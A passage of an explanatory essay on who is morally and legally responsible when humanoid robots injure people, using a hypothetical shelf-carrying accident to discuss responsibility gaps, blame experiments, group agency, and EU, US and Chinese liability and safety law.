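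Companies have mostly learned about the robots from trial periods. For example, BMW learned from its first trial how a humanoid needs to communicate with the production system. Companies could learn as much about the workers if they recorded workers' pace and pain before and after the robot arrived, and the time workers spent dealing with its failures. Workers would also need a say in what result would end the trial, because otherwise it would just be the first stage of the rollout.

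The evidence on monitoring is better, though it doesn't come from work with robots. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and they found that it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. Employers may therefore be able to limit monitoring with little loss of performance.

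California has tried to regulate the pace of warehouse work directly. Since 2022, the state has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks. In 2024 it fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses, and Amazon appealed. The law makes it easier to challenge an unreasonable quota, but disclosure alone does not reduce the amount of work a quota requires.

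An employer that uses robots could delete data about people's movements as soon as the safety system has used it, except for data from around the time of an accident or near miss. It could also let each picker delay the next shelf without giving a reason. If she does this mostly near the end of a shift, the pace is probably too high.

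## Who is morally responsible when a mixed group causes harm?

A worker who has to hurry has less time to check that a passageway is clear. If somebody then gets hurt, the worker may have contributed to the accident, but so may her employer, the robots' maker and a supervisor in another city.

Suppose two humanoids are carrying a long shelf unit through the service passage behind a shop. They stop at a corner and ask to leave their marked route. A worker looks down the passage, sees nobody and waves them on. A remote supervisor, who has eight other robots to look after, glances at the camera picture and approves. The night before, the maker sent the robots an update that lengthened their stride to save battery power. The longer stride makes the load swing 30 centimetres further out at the corner than it did yesterday. A passer-by comes out of a side door, and the end of the shelf unit breaks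 her wrist.

| | What they knew | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The passage looked empty, and the robots had taken the corner safely before. Nobody had told her about the update. | She could have kept the robots waiting. |
| Supervisor | She had the new route and one camera view. Her screen listed the update but not its effects. | She could have refused, or asked the worker to check the door. |
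| Employer | The public used the door, and updates installed themselves overnight. | It could have locked the door, delayed updates or hired more supervisors. |
| Maker | The new stride worked in tests of single robots. Nobody had tested it on pairs with long loads. | It could have tested pairs, warned the site or updated a few robots first. |
| Robots | They had data on their own positions, the load and the planned path. | They controlled every step, but only as their software determined. |
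| Passer-by | She knew nothing about the robots. | She could have opened the door more slowly. |

Nobody meant harm or knew all the facts that made it likely. Small changes to the table would change who is to blame. For example, if a colleague had warned the worker that morning about wide turns, her wave would look careless.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagined a very similar accident. A robot dog that can change its own walking style discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias argued that there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible. His argument has five premises:

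1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is responsible when it works as described, and the manufacturer when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use. Nobody can fully predict what it will do, or read what it has learned from the numbers inside its neural network.
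4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer therefore has enough control over some of its actions to deserve blame for them.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concluded that there is a growing class of harms for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it treats control as the ability to predict a particular action. Nobody could have predicted that this shelf unit would hit this passer-by, but the maker's engineers could have predicted that a longer stride might change how a pair swings a load, and a test with a shelf unit would have confirmed it. We blame a driver who speeds past a school even though she can't know which child will step out. Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind but dismisses it because a good average doesn't rule out errors. No engineer can rule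 out errors in an ordinary machine either.

The robots in the passage had also stopped learning before the update reached them, so the maker had a finished version to test. Matthias's argument would be stronger if the robots had changed their own stride on site during the night. Even then, the maker could have limited how much they changed it.

A gap can remain even when everyone is careful. Suppose the maker tested pairs with a hundred different loads and sent the update to a few robots first, but the wide swing happens only with this shelf unit on this floor. A small trial will usually miss an error that rare, as the earlier calculation for staged updates showed. If the employer and its staff were equally careful, nobody deserves blame for the broken wrist. Many accidents that don't involve learning machines are also nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle that falls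 into a hole because radio signals from Earth take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

### Many hands

Given the facts in the table, responsibility is hard to assign because several people did something slightly wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum illustrated it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to pick out the key people.

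Each person in our case can truthfully say that the accident would not have happened without the others. This is a poor excuse, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. If the worker and the supervisor each had a duty to check the door, each is fully to blame for not checking it. Compensation does have to be divided, because the payments must add up to the cost of the injury.

Someone whose contribution was tiny, such as one of 40 engineers who worked on the new stride, is harder to blame. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that large teams can spread blame so thinly that no member deserves blame in proportion to the harm. A company can reduce this problem by making one person decide whether each update is ready. Moon, Cunha and colleagues similarly treat updates in *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* as a separate phase of a robot's life, with its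 own accountability.

### Wanting someone to punish

The passer-by may want more than an explanation and her medical costs. Danaher cites psychological research in which people choose punishments according to what the offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. But a person deserves punishment in this sense only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, not just ordinarily careless.

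Probably nobody in our case meets that standard. The maker was careless not to test pairs, but it would have been reckless only if, say, its engineers had seen the loads swing and released the update anyway. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves to be punished.

Danaher accepts that when nobody deserves punishment, a strict believer in deserved punishment should see no missing punishment, because nobody has escaped it. But he worries that people will punish the wrong person, or lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody.

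### Can blame for deployment fill the gap?

The maker and the employer may be to blame for using robots whose behaviour they couldn't foresee. Danaher rejects a broad version of this view, that it is reckless to build any highly autonomous machine that might hurt someone. We don't judge the makers of other useful devices so harshly.

A narrower version works well here. The maker was entitled to build robots that learn to walk, but it was careless to change their stride overnight without testing pairs or warning the site. The employer was careless to let updates install automatically on robots that pass a public door. Even without foreseeing the swing, both could have realised that they didn't know what the update would do and that they could wait.

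Someone can also accept responsibility in advance. Danaher discusses a proposal by Thomas Hellström to treat robot makers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. If an executive has to sign for each update, and the site manager has to sign before it is installed, both have a reason to ask about pairs and long loads, and the passer-by knows who owes her an explanation.

The danger is that an executive will be blamed or punished because she signed, even if she was not at fault. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes being answerable, which means having to explain an action, from being accountable,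 which means being a fit target for blame or punishment. An executive can make herself answerable by signing, but whether she deserves blame still depends on what she knew and could have done.

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, or think they are rare. Our case supports the view that they are rare, since a gap appeared only when we assumed that everybody had been careful. But careful companies will still have accidents, so it is more plausible that gaps are rare than that they never occur.

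A gap might even be welcome. Danaher suggests it could make others more willing to listen to people who would rather reduce harm than punish offenders. For example, an engineer who doesn't fear punishment may be more willing to admit that her team skipped a test, and her admission could prevent another accident. But a careless company would welcome the gap too, and could widen it by testing less and therefore knowing less. Ignorance should therefore excuse only those who made a reasonable effort to find out.

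### The nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading.

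In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's original automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

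In the passage, a camera has recorded the worker's wave, and the supervisor's approval has a time stamp. Engineers could take weeks to discover that the new stride made the load swing wider, and by then everyone may have decided whom to blame. Elish points out that the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An employer can similarly protect its staff by not blaming anyone until someone has compared the old stride with the new one.

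The worker may be especially exposed to blame if she has little status. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue in *Who is responsible?* that when robots fail, people from disadvantaged groups may get more than their share of blame because others expect them to put things right. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and is mostly about gender.

A person in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. The supervisor did approve the route after only a glance. But someone responsible for ten robots can't study every request, so much of the blame for her hasty approval belongs to whoever assigned her that many robots.

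### Was anyone really in control?

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for what makes human control meaningful. They developed it for the debate about autonomous weapons, but Kozlovski notes that researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and smart homes. The "system" under control includes the people, rules and surroundings as well as the machine. It has to meet two conditions:

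- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do, and also appreciates her own moral responsibility for what it does.

To test tracking, we can ask whether the robots would have acted differently if the facts had been different. Suppose they would have stopped if the passer-by had been standing in the passage. Because she was behind the door, they swung the load as wide as if nobody could be there. So the system responded to people its sensors could detect but not to the risk that someone might come out, which was a good reason to take the corner slowly. The employer could fix this without changing the robots by keeping the door locked while a load goes past.

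Tracing fails as well. The maker's engineers understood the new stride but had never heard of the door, and they assumed each site would make its own checks. The worker and the supervisor knew people would hold them responsible for an accident but didn't understand the stride.

The employer can't fix this just by declaring the supervisor responsible, because, as Kozlovski explains, the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act. For example, a trained safety manager at the site could receive the test results for each update and delay the update until she had watched two robots carry a shelf unit round the corner.

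The standard is deliberately vague about how much this manager has to understand. Kozlovski raises the deeper problem that moral reasons don't always favour a single action. Suppose the door opens when the robots are halfway round the corner. If they stop suddenly, they may drop the load on the worker, and if they finish the turn, they may hit the passer-by. When the reasons on each side are evenly balanced or can't be compared, telling designers to make the robots respond to them doesn't settle what the robots should do.

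### Whom people actually blame

In most experiments on blame, people read about an accident and judge those involved. The results show how the public might react, which may differ from what is fair.

Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, compared how people assign blame for harm done by robots and by employees. In one of their three preregistered experiments, which had 179 American participants, some read that a robot had attacked an elderly neighbour with dementia who entered its owner's backyard. On a seven-point scale, they gave the owner about one point more blame than the robot. When the attacker was a human security guard, participants gave the employer 1.6 points less blame than the guard. The employer in our case owns the robots and employs the worker. If these results carry over, people will blame the employer more than the robots but less than the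 worker who waved them on.

People also seem to hold a human more responsible for harm when the human's teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as turning down loan applicants from a protected group. The story did not show which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being the human themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence for one explanation, that people think an AI has less freedom to act otherwise.

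Another experiment seems to contradict this. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* gave each of 300 people one of three stories about a legal decision. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, the human's average responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. But the stories also described how much authority the human had and how far she could intervene, whereas the bank stories gave both team members the same task. People probably assign responsibility according to how much control the story gives each party, so readers could blame a different party if a report begins with the worker's wave than if it begins with the robots' change of route.

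How much people blame a robot also depends on its design. Stedtler and Leventi describe a study by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, but blamed a non-autonomous one only about as much as environmental factors. Danaher cites earlier experiments in which people held robots more responsible if the robots looked more human, and less responsible if the robots explained what they were doing. He warns that companies could exploit this by designing robots that attract blame.

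People can blame a robot without letting the humans off, because the robot's part in an accident doesn't make anyone else's carelessness less serious. In practice, though, it can matter a great deal who then takes on the robot's share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors. Each judged two cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice, and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent gave the AI some of the fault.

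The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company. The range reflects different ways of calculating the proportion. In our case, people who first blamed the robots might end up shifting some of that blame to the passer-by.

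None of these results comes from a real group of people and robots. Moore and colleagues' experiment with Ping and Pong used a physical robot, but the robot's mistakes hurt nobody.

### Could the robots be responsible?

Danaher argued in 2016 that robots lack what blame requires, such as knowing that an action could cause harm and either intending that harm or being reckless about it. He doubted that machines would work with anything like human beliefs and intentions. That part of his argument is now dated, because some current robots use models that interpret instructions, apply written rules and give reasons for refusing a task. The robots in the passage might be able to explain why they took the corner so wide.

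But an explanation isn't enough to make a robot blameworthy. To blame someone is to ask her to recognise what she has done to somebody and to care about it, and there is no good evidence that robots can do either. A technician who restores the robot's old stride may prevent another injury, but this repairs the robot rather than punishing it.

Researchers who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2023 described responsibility in different ways. In the meeting's report, *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (edited by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues), Michael Fisher refers to "the responsibility that our robots have" once they become autonomous. The road map that Moon and colleagues wrote as a result of the meeting treats responsibility as fundamentally human. Treating it as human is the better rule for now, because only people can decide to test the next update properly.

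### Could the group be responsible?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can be responsible as groups. Suppose three managers at the maker agree to release the update only if the robots have had enough tests and the customers' sites are ready.

| | Enough tests? | Sites ready? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
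| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the two questions and act on the answers, the company releases the update, although two of the three think it shouldn't. The company's judgement therefore differs from what most of its members believe about the release. List and Pettit conclude that an organised group can be an agent with judgements of its own. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the relevant reasons, and controls what it does.

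The maker and the employer meet these conditions. The robots, worker and supervisor in the passage don't meet them as a group, because they have no shared way of reaching a judgement and their cooperation ends when the load is delivered.

Blaming the company is useful when each manager voted honestly and none of them seems to deserve much blame individually. If only individuals could be blamed, a company could avoid responsibility by spreading every decision across a committee. The most common objection is that a company is only its members and has no feelings, so it can't regret anything. List and Pettit can answer that a company can still admit a mistake and change how it makes decisions.

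Punishment is a harder problem. A fine may fall on shareholders and staff who had no vote, and Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, fining banks didn't satisfy people who wanted individual bankers punished. Blaming the company also shouldn't protect its managers. Manager B believed the sites weren't ready. If she said nothing as the update went out to robots that walk past a public door, she deserves some of the blame.

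## What does the law require, and who pays for an injury?

The passer-by with the broken wrist has medical bills, whatever anyone decides about Manager B. In law, a company can owe her money even if nobody who works there was careless.

Product safety law covers what makers must do before they sell a robot, and workplace safety law covers how employers must protect people once it is running. Public authorities enforce both, but an injured person does not normally get compensation under either. Compensation comes from whoever liability law holds responsible, or from an insurance scheme. A maker whose robot met every rule on the day of sale can still be liable for an accident a year later.

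### What Europe requires before sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and will require makers to prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress, both for people who work with a machine and for those who only share its space. A robot whose behaviour evolves must keep to the task and area its maker defined and, where relevant, make its planned actions clear to its operators. Designers must also avoid letting the machine set its operator's work rate, although a warehouse picker who only receives what the robots bring may not count as an operator.

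Walking robots have difficulty meeting the regulation's requirements. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and if its shape doesn't allow that, the maker must anchor it, which is impossible for a robot that walks. A power failure must not create a hazard either. A maker can fall short of such a requirement only if the state of the art makes it impossible to meet, and must then come as close as it can. So the regulation doesn't ban humanoids, but their makers will have to explain why they can't fully meet its requirements.

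Several robots that work towards the same end under common control count as a single machine, and somebody has to assess the risks of their interaction. When a warehouse buys robots from two makers, that duty may fall on the warehouse or on the firm that connected them. The regulation also allows remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines only to start them, stop them and move them to safety, and only while the supervisors can see the working area. The supervisor who approved a new route after a glance at one camera probably exceeded these limits.

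For most machines, the maker checks its own work, but an outside body must assess safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes a model that stopped learning before the robot left the factory. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use no longer learn, but it favours a reading that considers what a system can do, not only when it learns. Companies like Intertek sell these assessments, so it has an interest in the broader reading.

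Under the narrow reading, a maker that builds a frozen person-detection model into its own robot could probably approve the model without outside review. A model that the maker retrains and sends to its fleet every night is harder to classify, because each version is frozen but the robots' behaviour keeps changing.

The EU's AI Act was due to add further rules for AI in machinery by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, took machinery out of the Act's direct rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will include requirements for logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious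 for a long time.

The explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which should be true by August 2028. For the 18 months before then, makers must follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems but not the additional rules.

### Software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old directive covered products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a robot sold on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

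Under the new directive, software counts as a product. A maker is liable if its robot injures someone and lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts must consider the robot's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If the maker is outside the EU, as most humanoid makers are, the importer is liable too.

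A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It can't do so if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses to disclose it, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The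 maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The law firm Freshfields objects that judges may skip the hard work of taking evidence by declaring a case too complex for the claimant. That could happen, particularly with neural networks. But without the presumption, the harder a maker's software was to understand, the safer the maker would be from claims. Claimants also take a risk because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) points out, the loser typically pays the costs of a case in EU countries.

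The directive mainly covers companies that make or supply products, so it gives the passer-by little help against the shop that left its door unlocked. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have introduced disclosure rules and a presumption about causation for claims based on fault, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that someone used a robot carelessly therefore still depends on national law.

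### The United States: old rules for new robots

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for humanoids. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting power during repairs, and on an employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. OSHA can use a voluntary industry standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, less than the price of a NEO home robot.

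An injured employee normally claims workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays without proof of fault. In exchange, she usually can't sue her employer. In most states, it covers her medical costs and about two-thirds of her lost wages, up to a limit, but pays nothing for pain. A worker who earns $900 a week and misses 12 weeks would lose about $3,600 in wages.

An injured worker can still sue the robot's maker. After a machine killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979, his family sued the manufacturer, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983. Product law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to prove that the robot had a manufacturing or design defect, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. For a design defect, many courts require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible.

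### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted a humanoid on the market quickly. He says he warned the executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, Ngo reports in *Engineer says he was fired after warning...* (2025).

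Figure told reporters that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. No court appears to have ruled on them yet. Because this is an employment case, Gruendel could win without proving that the robots are unsafe to work beside. But if one of the robots injured somebody, a record that executives had received such a warning could be valuable evidence for the injured person.

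### What is binding in China

China has mandatory and recommended national standards, and companies may ignore the recommended ones unless a law or contract makes them binding. The six humanoid standards that take effect in April 2027 appear to be recommended, and the speed of 0.5 metres a second near people is advisory.

General laws are binding, though. Employers must train workers and control hazards under the Work Safety Law, and must pay into a work-injury insurance fund. Under the Civil Code, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault, and must warn customers or recall the product if it discovers a defect after sale. Ignoring the speed advice doesn't by itself break the law, but an injured person's lawyer would bring up a maker's failure to follow it.

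### Two makers, one update and a broken leg

Suppose a humanoid from one maker and a wheeled cart from another share a warehouse aisle. The humanoid used to keep the aisle reserved until it left. After an overnight update from its maker, it releases the reservation as soon as it puts down its tote. The next morning, the cart's software treats the aisle as free, and the cart drives into the humanoid's legs. The humanoid falls on a worker and breaks her leg.

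She has no idea why it fell. To find out, her lawyer needs records from at least three companies:

| Record | What it could establish | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions and installation dates | That the humanoid's behaviour changed overnight | Each maker |
| Test reports for the update | Whether anyone tried it with this cart | Humanoid's maker |
| Messages between the robots, with times | When the humanoid released the aisle and what the cart received | Employer or fleet-software supplier |
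| Positions, speeds and detections | Whether the cart could have seen the humanoid and stopped | Each maker |
| Site risk assessment | Who was supposed to check that the robots worked together | Employer |

If this happens in Germany, statutory accident insurance covers her treatment and replaces part of her income, and she normally can't sue her employer unless it acted intentionally. If she sued the humanoid's maker, she would argue that it should have foreseen how other robots would respond to the new reservations. The maker can't reply that the robot was safe when it left the factory, or reduce what it owes her by blaming the cart. If both robots were defective, she can claim the full amount from either maker, and the two can argue afterwards about how to share it. The accident insurer can also seek to recover what it has paid from the makers.

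The claim could still fail if the humanoid went on sale before 9 December 2026, because the old directive would then apply and the maker could argue that the defect arose later. Her lawyer could try to treat the update as a separate product with its own date, but that argument might not succeed. The claim could also fail if the court found that each robot worked as its maker described and that the fault lay in how the employer connected them. She would then have only the accident insurance, unless another firm had connected the robots.

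The records may also be gone by the time the injured person sues. She has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to sue. The European Union's machinery rules require logs of safety software versions to be kept for five years, but data on safety decisions for only one year, and only for robots with self-evolving behaviour. Both sets of data are kept exclusively to prove compliance to the authorities. A court could probably order a maker to disclose any data it still had, but a maker that had lawfully deleted the data might avoid the presumption of a defect.

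In the United States, workers' compensation would pay her soon after the accident, and she could then sue both makers. Her lawyer could demand documents and question engineers under oath, which is more than most European courts allow. But no federal rule requires that robots record these logs, so the lawyer should quickly tell all the companies in writing to preserve their data.

She would have to prove that a defect probably caused her injury, without the help of a general presumption like the European one. Courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from an unexplained malfunction, but usually only if the claimant can rule out other causes. In her case, each maker would blame the other's robot, and both would blame the employer. In some states a jury can assign part of the fault to the employer. The makers then owe her less, and she can't collect the employer's share from anyone.

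### Insurance, incident reports and data recorders

In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to be liable even when they are not at fault and to carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for a death or injury. Compulsory insurance would help injured shoppers and visitors most, because employees usually have cover already. It could also protect people if a robot's maker goes bankrupt, as Moxie's did. The European Union's new liability directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases, but doesn't oblige them to.

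Insurers object that they have too little data to set a price. If robots had worked 65,000 hours among people without an injury, and an average injury cost $100,000, the expected cost under the rule of three used earlier could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $4.60 per robot-hour. For a robot that works 4,000 hours a year, the upper figure comes to more than $18,000 a year. A cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range, and a large company could afford that more easily than a start-up. A public fund could share the early losses, but then taxpayers or careful makers would subsidise careless makers.

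Incident reporting would supply some of the missing data. American employers must already report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation or a hospital stay within 24 hours. These rules don't cover near misses or injuries to passers-by who aren't employees. Makers of automated cars have had to report certain crashes to the US road safety agency since 2021, and a similar rule for robots would be easy to write.

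Companies worry that lawyers will use their incident reports against them, and that an honest company will look more dangerous than one that hides its accidents. Keeping near-miss reports confidential would ease the worry about lawyers, as it does in American aviation, though the public would learn less. The worry about looking dangerous is harder to fix, but regulators could at least require companies to report the hours their robots spend near people, so that a fleet doesn't look more dangerous just because it is used more.

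Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", which would record what the robot sensed and decided, like the flight recorder on an aircraft. In the warehouse case, it would probably help the worker more than compulsory insurance, since her difficulty is finding out what happened. The main objection is privacy, because a recorder that keeps everything would also give her employer a recording of her working day. Manufacturers also fear it would expose their trade secrets, and a record of a neural network's inputs and outputs may not explain why the network made a decision.

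A recorder could address much of the privacy objection by overwriting its data every few minutes and saving it only after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop. An independent investigator could then hold the recording, and the injured person should have a right to see it. If the robots come from two makers, their clocks must also match. If the clocks differ by half a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second will appear half a metre from its true position, which could be enough to blame the wrong robot.
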